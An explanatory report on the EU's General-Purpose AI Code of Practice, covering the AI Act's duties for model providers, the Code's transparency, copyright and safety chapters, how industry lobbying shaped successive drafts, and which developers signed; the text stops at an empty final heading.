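# The EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice: which AI developers signed, which refused, and how far firms shaped the rules

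## What the Code is and what a signature changes

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code) is a voluntary set of commitments for companies that develop general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Companies can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence. Thirteen independent experts drafted the Code with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). The Commission, the EU's executive, released the final text on 10 July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it. Meta refused, and xAI signed only one of the three chapters.

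A company that refuses to sign the Code must still follow the AI Act, which sets the duties for every company that offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU. The Code deals with how a company proves that it meets those duties. Whether companies could block the EU's rules, or only soften or delay them, therefore depends on the text, because any company can decline the Code on its own but not the Act.

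### The duties in the AI Act

Most of the AI Act deals with AI systems, which are finished products such as a program that sorts job applications. Apart from bans, its strictest rules for systems apply to "high-risk" ones in sensitive uses like hiring. The rules for general-purpose models, which many of these products are built on, form a separate chapter with its own start dates. *AI Act* (2025), from the European Parliamentary Research Service, recounts that Parliament and the Council, which is made up of member state governments, added that chapter to the Commission's 2021 proposal.

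A general-purpose AI model (GPAI model) can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) set a rule of thumb: a model qualifies if it was trained with more than 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP, single arithmetic steps such as a multiplication) and can generate language, or turn text into images or video. Training a model with a billion parameters on a large dataset takes roughly that much computation. The Commission allows exceptions for models above the threshold that do only one narrow task and for models below it that do many.

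The duties fall on the provider, which is the company that develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name, wherever the company is based. A company can place a model on the market by offering it through a paid programming interface, as a free download, through a cloud service or inside an app. A company that fine-tunes somebody else's model becomes a provider only if the fine-tuning uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original.

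Every provider of a GPAI model has four main duties under *Article 53*, in the European Commission's consolidated text:

- to keep technical documentation of the model, including its training, its testing and its evaluation results, ready for the AI Office (the part of the Commission that supervises these companies) to request;
- to give companies that build the model into their own products the information they need to understand its abilities and limits;
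- to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and in particular for respecting rights holders who have opted out of text and data mining;
- to publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the training content, on a template from the AI Office.

Providers outside the EU must also appoint a representative inside it. Providers of models under a free and open-source licence are exempt from the first two duties and from appointing a representative, but they still need a copyright policy and a public summary. Under the European Commission's (2025) guidelines, a model does not qualify for the exemption if it is free for academics but requires payment for commercial use or for use above a certain scale. The Commission also generally treats the collection of users' personal data as a form of payment.

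The open-source exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale harm that the most capable models could cause. The definition on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* page refers to "high-impact capabilities" and to effects on public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities once its training has used more than 10²⁵ FLOP, a hundred times the figure for an ordinary GPAI model. If a developer generates 100 synthetic training samples and keeps the best ten, the computation for all 100 counts towards this total, unless the samples are publicly accessible. Computation used to test the finished model does not. The Commission can also designate a model below this threshold as having systemic risk, using criteria that it says include test results, the number of users and access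 to tools.

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. In the notification, the provider may argue that the model poses no systemic risk. The extra duties still apply from the moment the model meets the threshold, including while the Commission considers the argument. If the Commission accepts it, the duties end only when the provider is told of the decision.

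Article 55 contains those extra duties. The provider must evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave). It must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents without undue delay, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack. The article does not specify how many tests to run or what results should block a model's release. The legislators left those details to codes of practice, which the AI Office must encourage under Article 56.

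The original timetable had three dates:

- **2 August 2025:** the duties begin to apply to new models.
- **2 August 2026:** the Commission gains the power to enforce them.
- **2 August 2027:** models already on the market before 2 August 2025 must comply.

During the first of those years, the law was in force but nobody could enforce it, though the Commission insisted in its guidelines that the duties still applied. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to make formal requests for information, conduct its own evaluations of models, require providers to reduce risks or recall models, and impose fines. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies to companies with turnover above €500 million, so one with turnover of €100 billion could be fined up to €3 billion.

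### The three chapters

*The European Union's AI code of practice* (Marcelin and Apraxine, 2025) counts 40 measures under the Code's 12 commitments. Most of them, 32, are in the Safety and Security chapter, which applies only to the few companies whose models carry systemic risk. The Copyright chapter has five measures and the Transparency chapter has three.

Under the Transparency chapter, a signatory fills in a standard Model Documentation Form before releasing a model. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the form covers licensing, architecture, intended uses, training methods, the origin of the data, and energy and computing use. The signatory keeps the form for ten years and updates it when something material changes. It provides the form to the AI Office on request and must give companies that build on the model a shorter set of the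 information within 14 days. The Code encourages signatories to publish the information but does not require it.

The Copyright chapter is mostly about web crawlers, the programs that collect training text. A signatory agrees not to get around paywalls and similar barriers, to exclude websites that courts or authorities have identified as persistent infringers, and to obey robots.txt, a file listing what crawlers should not access on a website. It also agrees to build in safeguards against outputs that reproduce protected works and to open a channel for complaints. These measures show that the company has a copyright policy, as Article 53 requires, but not that it complies with copyright law, so a publisher can still sue. The chapter makes this distinction itself, in a sentence reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu.

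The Safety and Security chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* creates most of the work for a frontier developer. Well before release, the company must write a Safety and Security Framework, a standing document on how it finds, measures and limits systemic risk. The Framework must define measurable risk tiers, based mainly on what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. It must also estimate when the company will have a model that exceeds the highest tier reached so far. The company must approve the Framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before release, and must give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days.

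The company then assesses the model in a fixed sequence. It identifies the risks, including some that the Code specifies for every company; the law firm Paul Weiss (2025) mentions easier development of chemical or biological weapons and loss of control over the model. It works out scenarios, runs evaluations that include open-ended testing for surprises, and estimates how probable and how severe each harm would be. Then it decides whether the risks are acceptable, with a safety margin for weak tests and for safeguards that users may break. If the risks are not acceptable, it has to withhold or restrict the model, add protections, and repeat the sequence.

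The company sets its own tiers and judges its own model against them. As a check on that judgment, it must give the AI Office a Model Report by the time of release, justifying the decision to go ahead. The report must include the relevant evaluation results, at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, a description of the safeguards and their limits, and any reports by outside evaluators. If no outside evaluator took part, the company must explain why the Code allowed that. A company acting in good faith may deliver the full report up to 15 business days late, provided it sends an interim version without delay. It must update the report for its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions.

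Obligations continue after release. The company must give independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safety restrictions, unless the model is no riskier than one already shown to be safe. It normally may not delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. After learning that its model was involved in a serious incident, the company must also send a first report within two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. Other commitments cover responsibility for risk within the company, whistleblower protection and record-keeping. The public sees less than the AI Office does, because signatories publish summaries of the Framework and Model Reports only "if and insofar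 as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk.

### What signing does in law

Article 53 states that providers "may rely on codes of practice" to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard exists, and Article 55 has a matching rule for models with systemic risk. On 1 August 2025 the Commission and the AI Board, which has one representative from each member state, made the required finding that the Code was adequate for this purpose. Since then, signatories that keep their commitments have been able to use the Code to demonstrate compliance.

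Following the Code is only evidence that a company complies with the Act. Samwald and colleagues wrote in the chapter's objectives that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance". The Commission could in principle find that a company had followed the Code fully and still broken the Act.

The stronger protection is a presumption of conformity, which means that a company counts as compliant until someone shows otherwise. Only harmonised standards confer it. European standards bodies write these technical standards at the Commission's request, and the EU then publishes them in its Official Journal. As of October 2026, the Commission had not requested one for GPAI models, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service. So no GPAI provider can currently have the presumption for its duties under this chapter, whether or not it signed the Code.

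Summaries of the Code often blur this. Paul Weiss raised the prospect of a "potential safe harbour" (a rule that shields anyone who follows set steps) and told clients that the AI Office would treat signatories who comply with the Code as complying with the Act. The Commission adds to the confusion by presenting the Code as a practical tool comparable to harmonised standards. The two may well feel alike in day-to-day supervision, but signatories are relying on the Commission's promises about how it will act, and the Commission can amend or withdraw its guidelines on its own.

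Signing the Code has benefits. For signatories, the European Commission will focus its enforcement on whether they keep to the Code, and it may count their commitments as a mitigating factor when it sets a fine. It also said it would give signatories credit for good faith if they had not put everything in place straight after signing. This offer had limited value because the Commission could not penalise anybody until August 2026.

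In its questions and answers on signing, the European Commission (2025) says that a provider may opt out of individual chapters, but then loses the benefit of signing for the duties those chapters cover. A signatory may also withdraw entirely at any time.

Two other Commission powers affected how much a company could achieve by refusing to sign. If the Code had not been ready by 2 August 2025, or had proved inadequate, the Commission could have written common rules for all providers, and *Article 56* still contains that fallback. The original Act also let the Commission formally approve a code and give it "general validity within the Union" (artificialintelligenceact.eu preserves the passage). The Digital Omnibus on AI, the law that amended the Act in 2026, removed that power, and with it one way the Commission might have extended the Code beyond the companies that signed it.

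### The same model from two companies

Suppose two companies based outside the EU release identical models in the EU in late 2026, each trained with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. One has signed all three chapters of the Code and the other has signed none. Only their paperwork differs. Both must notify the Commission within two weeks, appoint a representative, test the model, reduce its risks, secure it, and publish a training summary on the same template.

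| | Signatory | Non-signatory |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of safety work | Full Framework within five business days of approving it; Model Report by release | A report on the measures it has taken and an explanation of how they satisfy the Act, in a form it chooses |
| Technical documentation | The Code's standard form, on request | Its own document with the content the Act prescribes, on request |
| Information for companies building on the model | Within 14 days of a request | Required, with no fixed number of days |
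| First report of a serious incident | Within 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | "Without undue delay" |
| Later questions from the AI Office | Mostly about whether it keeps to the Code | Possibly more requests for information and for access to the model |
| Setting of a fine | Code commitments may reduce it | No reduction on that ground |

Signatories give the AI Office more information at the start and on fixed dates. Non-signatories have more freedom, but they must show for themselves that their measures are sufficient, and the AI Office will typically want more detail because it knows less about them. The Commission also suggests that they carry out a gap analysis, comparing their measures with the Code's line by line. They don't have to do it that way, but the suggestion shows that the regulator still uses the Code as a benchmark for companies that haven't signed.

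Suppose hackers steal a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. A signatory has five days from learning of the theft to file a first report, while a non-signatory has no such deadline and might take three weeks. The Commission would judge whether three weeks is "undue delay", and if the company challenged that decision, the EU's Court of Justice would rule on it. A company can also sign only part of the Code. According to the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it is a signatory for safety but not for transparency or copyright.

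### Who can change which text

The Act sets the dates, duties and fines, and only another law can change them. The Commission has to propose that law, and the elected European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, then have to agree on the same text. Either can amend the proposal or let it fail. The Digital Omnibus on AI followed this process. The European Parliament (2026) adopted its position on 16 June after reaching a deal with the Council, and the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) is dated 8 July. A company that wanted a later deadline therefore had to persuade the Commission first, then a majority of legislators and of governments.

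The guidelines and the Code are much easier to change. The Commission can rewrite its guidelines without a vote in Parliament. The AI Office reviews the Code at least every two years and may organise an update. If it does, it invites the signatories to sign the new version, and they can decline.

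## How the Code was drafted and what changed

Companies, campaigners and rights holders argued over the wording of the Code for ten months, and the drafters published three versions before the final one. Many of the requests are public, so readers can compare what each side asked for with what it got. Companies got rid of the numerical targets entirely but failed to make outside testing optional. Each side won something on copyright and the list of risks.

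### The drafters and the timetable

The AI Office chose the Code's 13 authors, who also chaired its four working groups. They included Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern machine learning, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. The group's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, 2024) says the AI Office looked for expertise and independence, including an absence of financial interests. The Office also gave the chairs legal advice and organisational support. About 1,000 participants took part, and the model developers among them had separate workshops with the chairs.

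The timetable was tight. An opening consultation drew 427 submissions, and the first draft followed on 14 November 2024, with two weeks for comments. The law firm Freshfields noted in *EU AI Act unpacked #19* (2024) that this draft included some obligations that were not in the Act, which became the companies' main complaint. The drafters received 354 responses and published the second draft on 19 December, with comments due by 15 January. The second draft drew another 336 responses, according to Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues' *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which was published on 11 March 2025 and gave participants 19 days to respond.

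The Act called for a finished Code by 2 May 2025. The European Commission still expected the final text in May when it released the third draft (*Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published*, 2025). The final text appeared on 10 July, almost ten weeks late and about three weeks before the duties began to apply.

The chairs published no further draft between March and July. In *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (2025), Nemitz and Oueslati alleged that a few leading US companies had exclusive access to the latest version during that time. Nemitz is a former Commission director, and Oueslati works at The Future Society, a nonprofit that had protested against the third draft. They did not name the companies or explain how they knew. If they are right, those companies could comment on wording that the other participants saw only once it was final.

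### The papers that companies filed

Germany requires lobbyists to publish the main position papers they send to its government and parliament, and its lobby register contains several papers on the Code. The entry *Erarbeitung von Sicherheitsstandards für KI-Modelle und Sicherstellung von internationaler Harmonisierung* (Lobbyregister, 2024) lists Google Germany as the filer of two papers on the second draft. One is a two-page *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*. The other, the seven-page *Position Paper on v2 of the draft GPAI Code*, is a joint paper by several model providers, though it is often treated as Google's own. It refers to "the companies endorsing this letter" without naming them.

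Microsoft's German subsidiary filed *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft* and *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*. The five-page paper on the third draft does not carry Microsoft's name, but the register entry *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz (KI Verordnung)* (Lobbyregister, 2024) confirms that the subsidiary filed it. Microsoft's paper on the second draft and the providers' joint paper share whole sentences, for example on trade secrets, so Microsoft probably endorsed the joint paper or helped to write it.

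Google sent its two papers to German ministries in the second half of February 2025, a month after comments on the second draft had closed. Microsoft sent its paper on the third draft to the economics ministry on 8 April, nine days after that deadline. So companies were making their case to national governments as well as answering the chairs' surveys. Those governments' representatives on the AI Board would later have to assess whether the Code was adequate.

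In a leaked paper, Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach" and a significant threat to AI innovation in the EU, according to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* (2025), an investigation by two campaign groups.

The table shows how the provisions that the companies and their critics fought over developed.

| | Second draft (December 2024) | Third draft (March 2025) | Final text (July 2025) |
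|---|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluation before release | Required in specified cases | Still a commitment | Required, with two exceptions |
| Numerical indicators | Dozens, many with percentage targets | None | None |
| Discrimination | On the mandatory list | On an optional list | Off the mandatory list, but companies must consider risks to fundamental rights |
| Harmful manipulation | On the mandatory list | On the mandatory list | On the mandatory list |
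| Copyright opt-outs | robots.txt, plus best efforts on other machine-readable signals | Core measures kept in simpler form | robots.txt, plus signals that are standardised or widely adopted |
| Near-misses | Reporting encouraged | Part of the reporting duty | No separate report |

### Testing by outsiders

In an external evaluation, qualified people who are independent of the provider test its model. After the first draft, some participants wanted stricter rules on external evaluation, and others wanted it to be entirely voluntary. Providers argued that there were still too few qualified evaluators. They also feared that mandatory external evaluation would turn into a licensing system, with no company able to release a model without approval.

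In the second draft, the chairs kept the duty but limited it to specified cases. A company that searched in good faith for a qualified evaluator and found none could rely on its own tests if it justified this in its Model Report. It could also reject an evaluator's conclusions if it recorded the disagreement. The chairs wrote that they made these changes to address the concerns of both providers and the groups that wanted mandatory testing. This is one of the few places where they connected a change to the companies' requests.

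The providers wanted more, and asked in their joint paper that the Code merely encourage external evaluation, and only when a company both lacked the expertise to assess the risk itself and could not show that its model added no risk beyond models already on the market. Large developers employ specialists in all these fields and would rarely have lacked the expertise, so this wording would have made outside testing before release rare as well as voluntary.

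The providers objected most strongly to the access that evaluators would get. The second draft included "white-box" and "grey-box" access, which let an evaluator examine all or some of a model's internal workings as well as its answers. The providers called this a "red line" because of the danger to security and intellectual property. They wanted evaluators to use only the application programming interface (API) through which customers send requests to a model, and they wanted companies to decide whether to publish the results.

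Microsoft asked again in April for external testing to be voluntary, which shows that the third draft had not granted the request. Microsoft cited recital 114, a passage in the Act's introductory text that allows for internal or external testing as appropriate. The chairs had cited the same recital to defend their own approach. "As appropriate" can mean that the company chooses, as Microsoft argued, or that some situations call for an outside tester, as the chairs argued.

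The chairs' reading prevailed in the final Safety and Security chapter, which requires a company to bring in independent evaluators before release unless its model is at least as safe as one already shown to be safe, or the company has searched for qualified evaluators and failed to appoint any. Having good evaluators on its own staff does not exempt it. The result on access was mixed. After release, evaluators get access to versions with few safety restrictions, which goes well beyond what a customer sees, but a company may provide it through an API. The companies did worse on publication than they had under the second draft, which let evaluators publish after a 60-day notice period. The final limit is 30 business days, or about six weeks.

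### Numerical targets

The second draft attached key performance indicators (KPIs) to many of its measures so that the AI Office could check them against a number. For example, at least 80% of the evaluations used for the highest level of risk should be state of the art, and independent parties should have reproduced half of them. Another target covered elicitation, which means getting a model to show its full abilities during a test. For the highest risks, a company was to spend 75% as many engineering hours on elicitation as on its largest internal project unrelated to safety.

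Microsoft argued that a quota of engineering hours would lock in present methods and discourage companies from automating the work. Google wrote that the KPIs created perverse incentives and would distract from real model safety. These are reasonable objections to the hours quota, because a company could meet it by working slowly. They apply less well to other KPIs, such as the requirement to report the uncertainty of every evaluation, which is difficult to meet without doing better science.

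The chairs had called the indicators preliminary from the start. In the third draft they removed all of them, "sharpened" the reporting commitments instead, and told participants not to expect any in the final version, which has none. This was the companies' clearest victory, because the AI Office now has to judge from a company's reports whether its testing was good enough, with few fixed numbers to measure it against.

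The providers had asked to drop the requirement to repeat evaluations every six months and to test again only after a material change. The final text kept six-monthly updates for a company's most capable models.

### The list of systemic risks

The Code names certain risks that every provider of a model with systemic risk must assess. Providers have more say in whether other risks count as systemic, so this list sets the minimum they have to do.

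The first draft's list of systemic risks covered cyberattacks, chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, loss of control over a model, large-scale manipulation or disinformation, and large-scale discrimination, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's *European Commission publishes first draft of GPAI Code of Practice*. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, wanted the discrimination entry broadened, arguing that "large-scale" could lead companies to neglect harm to small minorities (CDT, 2024). It also argued that covering only "illegal" discrimination was too narrow, because it was unclear how anti-discrimination law applied to these models. The second draft kept both restrictions.

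The providers wanted the entry on discrimination removed. They argued in their joint paper that discrimination does not come specifically from the high-impact capabilities of the most advanced models and depends heavily on how a model is used in a finished product. For example, a model might discriminate when an employer uses it to rank job applicants, but its developer would struggle to measure that in advance. The providers added that the chairs had themselves suggested the removal, in an open question on the feedback form for the second draft.

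In the third draft, the chairs moved it to an appendix of risks for "potential consideration", along with other risks to fundamental rights, child sexual abuse material and intimate images made without consent. Providers would select these risks if they thought them relevant.

Seven members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the AI Act wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology. They were alarmed that assessing risks to fundamental rights and democracy had become "suddenly entirely voluntary", Agence Europe's *Latest version of General Purpose AI Code of Practice* reported. (Corporate Europe Observatory counted eight signatories, including former members.) A coalition including Article 19, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the children's rights group 5Rights also wrote to Virkkunen, in *Civil society's urgent warning*. CAIDP, an AI policy group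 that took part in the drafting, also objected to the downgrade, as did CDT in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025).

Both sides could point to the Act's definition of systemic risk. The companies relied on its first part, under which a risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. Small, old models also discriminate, so the companies did not consider discrimination specific to the capabilities of the most advanced ones. The critics relied on the second part, which concerns a risk's impact and lists fundamental rights. CDT added that the most advanced models would amplify existing harms because so many products are built on them.

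The companies' argument had a basis in the text, since a risk must meet the first condition as well as the second. But the third draft went further than that argument justifies. An advanced model's capabilities might well create new risks to fundamental rights, for example by making it cheap to monitor millions of people's messages. Nothing in the definition justifies treating such risks as optional while manipulation stays mandatory.

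The coalition also objected to the chairs' practical reasons. In an explainer on the third draft, the chairs had said they wanted to make compliance as easy as possible by building on safety frameworks that many companies already used. The coalition replied that nearly all of those frameworks did not address human rights, and that Meta's and Google's left out bias and discrimination. It also warned that outside evaluators would examine only the risks that the company had chosen to identify, so any risk the company left out would also escape independent testing.

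The members of Parliament and campaigners who had criticised the drafts won part of what they wanted in the final text. The providers kept discrimination from returning to the mandatory list, which has four entries: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. But when a company draws up its own list of possible systemic risks, it must now consider each of five types of risk taken from the Act's definition, including risks to fundamental rights, which it could previously pass over altogether. The company still decides whether such a risk is systemic for its model.

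By contrast, the chairs kept harmful manipulation on the mandatory list, although Microsoft had asked them in April to move it to the optional appendices. Microsoft argued that manipulation is not specific to high-impact capabilities and depends on the finished product, using almost exactly the sentence that the providers had used about discrimination. It added that the Act already bans manipulative AI systems.

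### Copyright opt-outs

EU law lets companies copy publicly available works for text and data mining unless the rights holder has opted out in an appropriate way. The drafting dispute was about which opt-outs an AI company has to notice.

The simplest machine-readable opt-out is robots.txt, a file controlled by whoever runs the website. A photographer therefore can't use it for pictures that appear on other people's sites. To address this, the second draft asked companies to follow robots.txt and to make "best efforts" to respect other machine-readable opt-outs, including ones attached to an individual work, such as a note in an image file.

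The providers wanted this second requirement removed, or at least reduced to "reasonable efforts". They argued that it was unclear which standards they would have to follow, and that opt-outs for individual works are impractical because no authoritative record shows who owns what. Microsoft also asked for changes to the third draft's wording on robots.txt, but its request is ambiguous and could mean either more or fewer kinds of opt-out.

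They did not get the removal. The final text requires signatories to follow robots.txt, as well as other machine-readable protocols that a European or international standards body has adopted or that are state of the art and widely used by rights holders. It gives metadata attached to individual works as an example. Companies gained some certainty, because they can ignore a signal that hardly anyone uses. Rights holders kept the principle that following robots.txt is not enough, but the Code does little for an author who opts out in an unusual way.

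Companies gained more elsewhere in the copyright chapter. Under the second draft, they were to check whether datasets bought or taken from others had been collected lawfully, if necessary by examining random samples. The providers objected that this reversed the burden of proof, because developers would have to show they had not infringed copyright before anyone accused them. The third draft reduced the check to "reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information", as Corporate Europe Observatory reported, and the final text omits it. The number of copyright measures fell from eleven in the second draft to six in the third and five in the final version. That version kept the contact point for rights holders' complaints, which the providers had also wanted to remove.

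Authors were unhappy with these changes. Nicole Pfister Fetz of the European Writers' Council told the investigators that companies had used writers' works without asking, "and now we have to prove they used it".

### Near-misses

A near-miss is an event that almost became a serious incident, such as when a model gives someone working instructions for an attack but the police prevent it. Aviation regulators collect reports of near-misses because these events are more common than crashes and often have the same causes.

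The first draft mentioned near-misses in one place and left them out in another. The chairs resolved this in the second draft by encouraging companies to report them. The third draft made this reporting mandatory, which moved the Code away from what companies wanted. Microsoft asked for the change to be reversed, arguing that the term "near-miss" was unclear and that the Act covers only confirmed incidents.

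It got most of what it asked for. Under the final text, a company does not have to file a report when nothing serious has happened. When it does report a serious incident, it must include patterns from its monitoring that appear connected to the incident, which can include near-miss data. The AI Office therefore learns about near-misses mainly after a related harm has occurred, too late for the early warning that makes such data useful in aviation.

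### The lobbying investigation

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which both campaign against corporate influence on politics, published their investigation in April 2025, before the final text existed. They interviewed participants, some anonymously, and analysed lobby papers by Google, Microsoft and Meta. They concluded that large technology companies had "structural advantages" in the drafting and used them to weaken the Code.

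The evidence on access is mostly solid. Corporate Europe Observatory counted 15 US companies on the reported list of organisations invited to the provider workshops, nearly half of the total, including Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, Apple, OpenAI and Anthropic. About 350 other organisations could not attend these workshops, and sources said those organisations never received the promised minutes. In the larger meetings, they submitted written questions in advance and voted on them, and the AI Office normally took the top ten. They could not unmute themselves or write comments. Civil society groups had their own workshop only after the third draft. Dinah van der Geest of Article 19 said they were told then that only minor changes were still possible.

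Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, denied the charge, saying that nobody had received "structural favouring" and that everyone had been able to contribute equally and by the same routes, as Kroet reported in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*. His claim of equal access is hard to reconcile with the Commission's announcement of the third draft, which offered dedicated workshops to providers and member state representatives, while the chairs only planned to invite civil society to further workshops.

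Article 56 of the Act offered a better defence, because it expressly allows the AI Office to invite providers to help draw up a code and gives civil society a supporting role. Jimmy Farrell of Pour Demain, a think tank that signed the coalition's letter, told the investigators that the arrangement could be seen as a compromise for this reason. Google complained to the Commission in January 2025 that other stakeholders heavily outweighed model developers. That is true of the number of participants, but it does not account for who could speak directly to the drafters.

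The investigators also looked at the contractors the Commission hired to support the drafting: the consultancies Wavestone and Intellera, and the Centre for European Policy Studies, a think tank. Wavestone had helped French companies adopt Microsoft's AI assistant and won a Microsoft partner award in 2024. Intellera belongs to Accenture, which works with Microsoft, Google and Amazon. All the largest US technology companies were paying members of the think tank. Insiders said that the contractors collected questions, prepared meetings, and reviewed or summarised written comments. Summarising hundreds of submissions can affect which arguments reach the drafters, but the investigators found no comment that had been distorted or left out. They consulted Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, who said that such ties do not automatically amount to a conflict of interest but may be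 problematic from a democratic point of view.

In May 2025 the two groups complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. Kroet's *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* reports their argument that Wavestone and Intellera had a direct commercial interest in the rules and that the Commission should have rejected both consultancies. In a 2020 case, the Ombudsman had warned the Commission about giving policy contracts to companies with a stake in the market concerned. The Ombudsman can make recommendations but cannot cancel a contract or change the Code.

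The investigators' claim about influence is harder to establish. They wrote that the companies "got their way" on discrimination, and they took identical wording in Google's and Microsoft's papers as a sign of coordination. The joint paper confirms that the companies coordinated, and their request came before the change, but the change may have had another cause. The chairs had themselves raised the removal of discrimination before the providers' paper reached the ministries, and the definition of systemic risk gave them a legal reason for it. In February 2025, between the second and third drafts, Virkkunen also promised that the Code would not create "any extra burden". At the time, the Commission was cutting regulation more widely and the US government was attacking EU technology rules. The companies may have helped to bring about that political shift, but their papers on the Code cannot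 show whether they did.

Companies did not get everything they asked for. The chairs rejected Microsoft's argument about manipulation, which was the same one providers had made about discrimination. They also made near-miss reporting stricter in the third draft and kept outside evaluation after providers had objected to it twice. Twelve European digital trade associations called the third draft "an encouraging - but still insufficient - step", according to Agence Europe's *Several European digital lobbies warn of administrative burden*.

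Companies could, however, refuse to sign. The coalition feared that the chairs were "under huge pressure to minimise the Code to gain maximum sign up", and Nemitz and Oueslati thought that some officials had come to measure the Code's success by its signatures. A civil society representative told the investigators that the Code would be "a joke" without the large companies, so the drafters would offer them enough to sign but not everything they wanted. Meta had announced in February that it would not sign, and Google had cast doubt on its own participation during the drafting.

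## OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sign

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all announced within three weeks of the Code's publication that they would sign it, although Google still had objections. They already did much of what the Safety and Security chapter requires, so they had less to change than a company starting from nothing. They still had to do some new work, such as assessing whether a model could manipulate people and reporting to a regulator on fixed dates. All three have since published new or revised safety policies, but the public cannot see most of what they send to the AI Office.

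### Three announcements

The French developer Mistral was the first leading AI company to commit to the Code. OpenAI was second, on 11 July 2025, a day after the Code was published, according to MLex's *OpenAI commits to EU code of practice for general-purpose AI models* (2025). In *The EU Code of Practice and future of AI in Europe*, OpenAI made its commitment conditional on the AI Board approving the existing version, so it was not promising to accept a stricter text if the governments on the Board asked for one. They did not, and the Board approved the existing version on 1 August.

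OpenAI argued that the Code reinforced things it already did. It had published a safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, in 2023, and it issued its major releases with "system cards" describing what a model can do and which risks the company tested for. Most of its statement was about business in Europe. OpenAI called EU countries some of its top markets, offered to work with governments on data centres and education, and said it had expressed interest in joining the EU's AI Gigafactories, a programme to build large computing centres. It asked Brussels to keep compliance simple for start-ups and to examine how EU rules affect the supply of energy and training data, but it did not object to any particular measure.

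Anthropic followed on 21 July, according to PPC Land's *Anthropic commits to EU AI Code of Practice compliance*. Anthropic wrote that the Code advanced principles the company had long supported, and that the Code's mandatory frameworks "build upon Anthropic's own Responsible Scaling Policy", its safety policy since 2023. Rules modelled on a company's policy suit that company because its competitors have more to change.

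Anthropic mainly asked for flexibility. It had revised its policy several times in less than two years, for example to clarify which attackers one of its security standards was meant to stop. It expected methods for assessing risk to keep changing, and wanted industry bodies such as the Frontier Model Forum, which it had helped found, to play a large part in developing them.

Google did not agree to sign until 30 July, three days before the duties began to apply, according to The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). It was the only one of the three to criticise the Code's content. In *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice*, Google warned that the rules could hold back AI in Europe if they went beyond EU copyright law, delayed approvals or forced companies to reveal trade secrets. It did not say which measures it meant, but providers had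 also complained about copyright and trade secrets in the second draft. Google acknowledged that the final version was closer to Europe's economic goals than the first. It asked the AI Office to apply the Code proportionately and promised to keep arguing for rules that favour innovation.

Microsoft had indicated that it would probably sign. Kroet (2025) reported on 1 August that the Commission's first list of 26 signatories included Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral.

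### Who is on the list

By September 2026, the European Commission's list of signatories had shrunk to 21 companies, plus xAI, which signed only one chapter. The best-known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and IBM. The other 15 are Mistral AI, Cohere, Aleph Alpha, Black Forest Labs, ServiceNow, WRITER, Pleias, Bria AI, LINAGORA, Fastweb, Almawave, Domyn, Dweve, Open Hippo and AI Studio Delta. Meta and large Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list.

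No major developer has left the code. The European Commission once listed 28 names, eight of which no longer appear: Accexible, AI Alignment Solutions, Cyber Institute, Euc Inovação Portugal, Humane Technology, Lawise, re-inventa and Virtuo Turing. A ninth, Re-AuditIA, was on the European Commission (2025) list of 4 August 2025 but on neither of the later lists. The current list has 21 names, and only AI Studio Delta was not among the 28.

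The Commission's page gives no reason for the departures. Some of these companies may have withdrawn, which signatories can do at any time. Others may never have needed to sign. The Commission invited "potential future" providers as well as existing ones, and a small company that builds products on somebody else's model has no provider duties, so it has nothing to gain from the Code. The fall from 26 to 21 is therefore weak evidence that the companies the Code was mainly written for have become disillusioned with it.

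### Why signing could cost less than refusing

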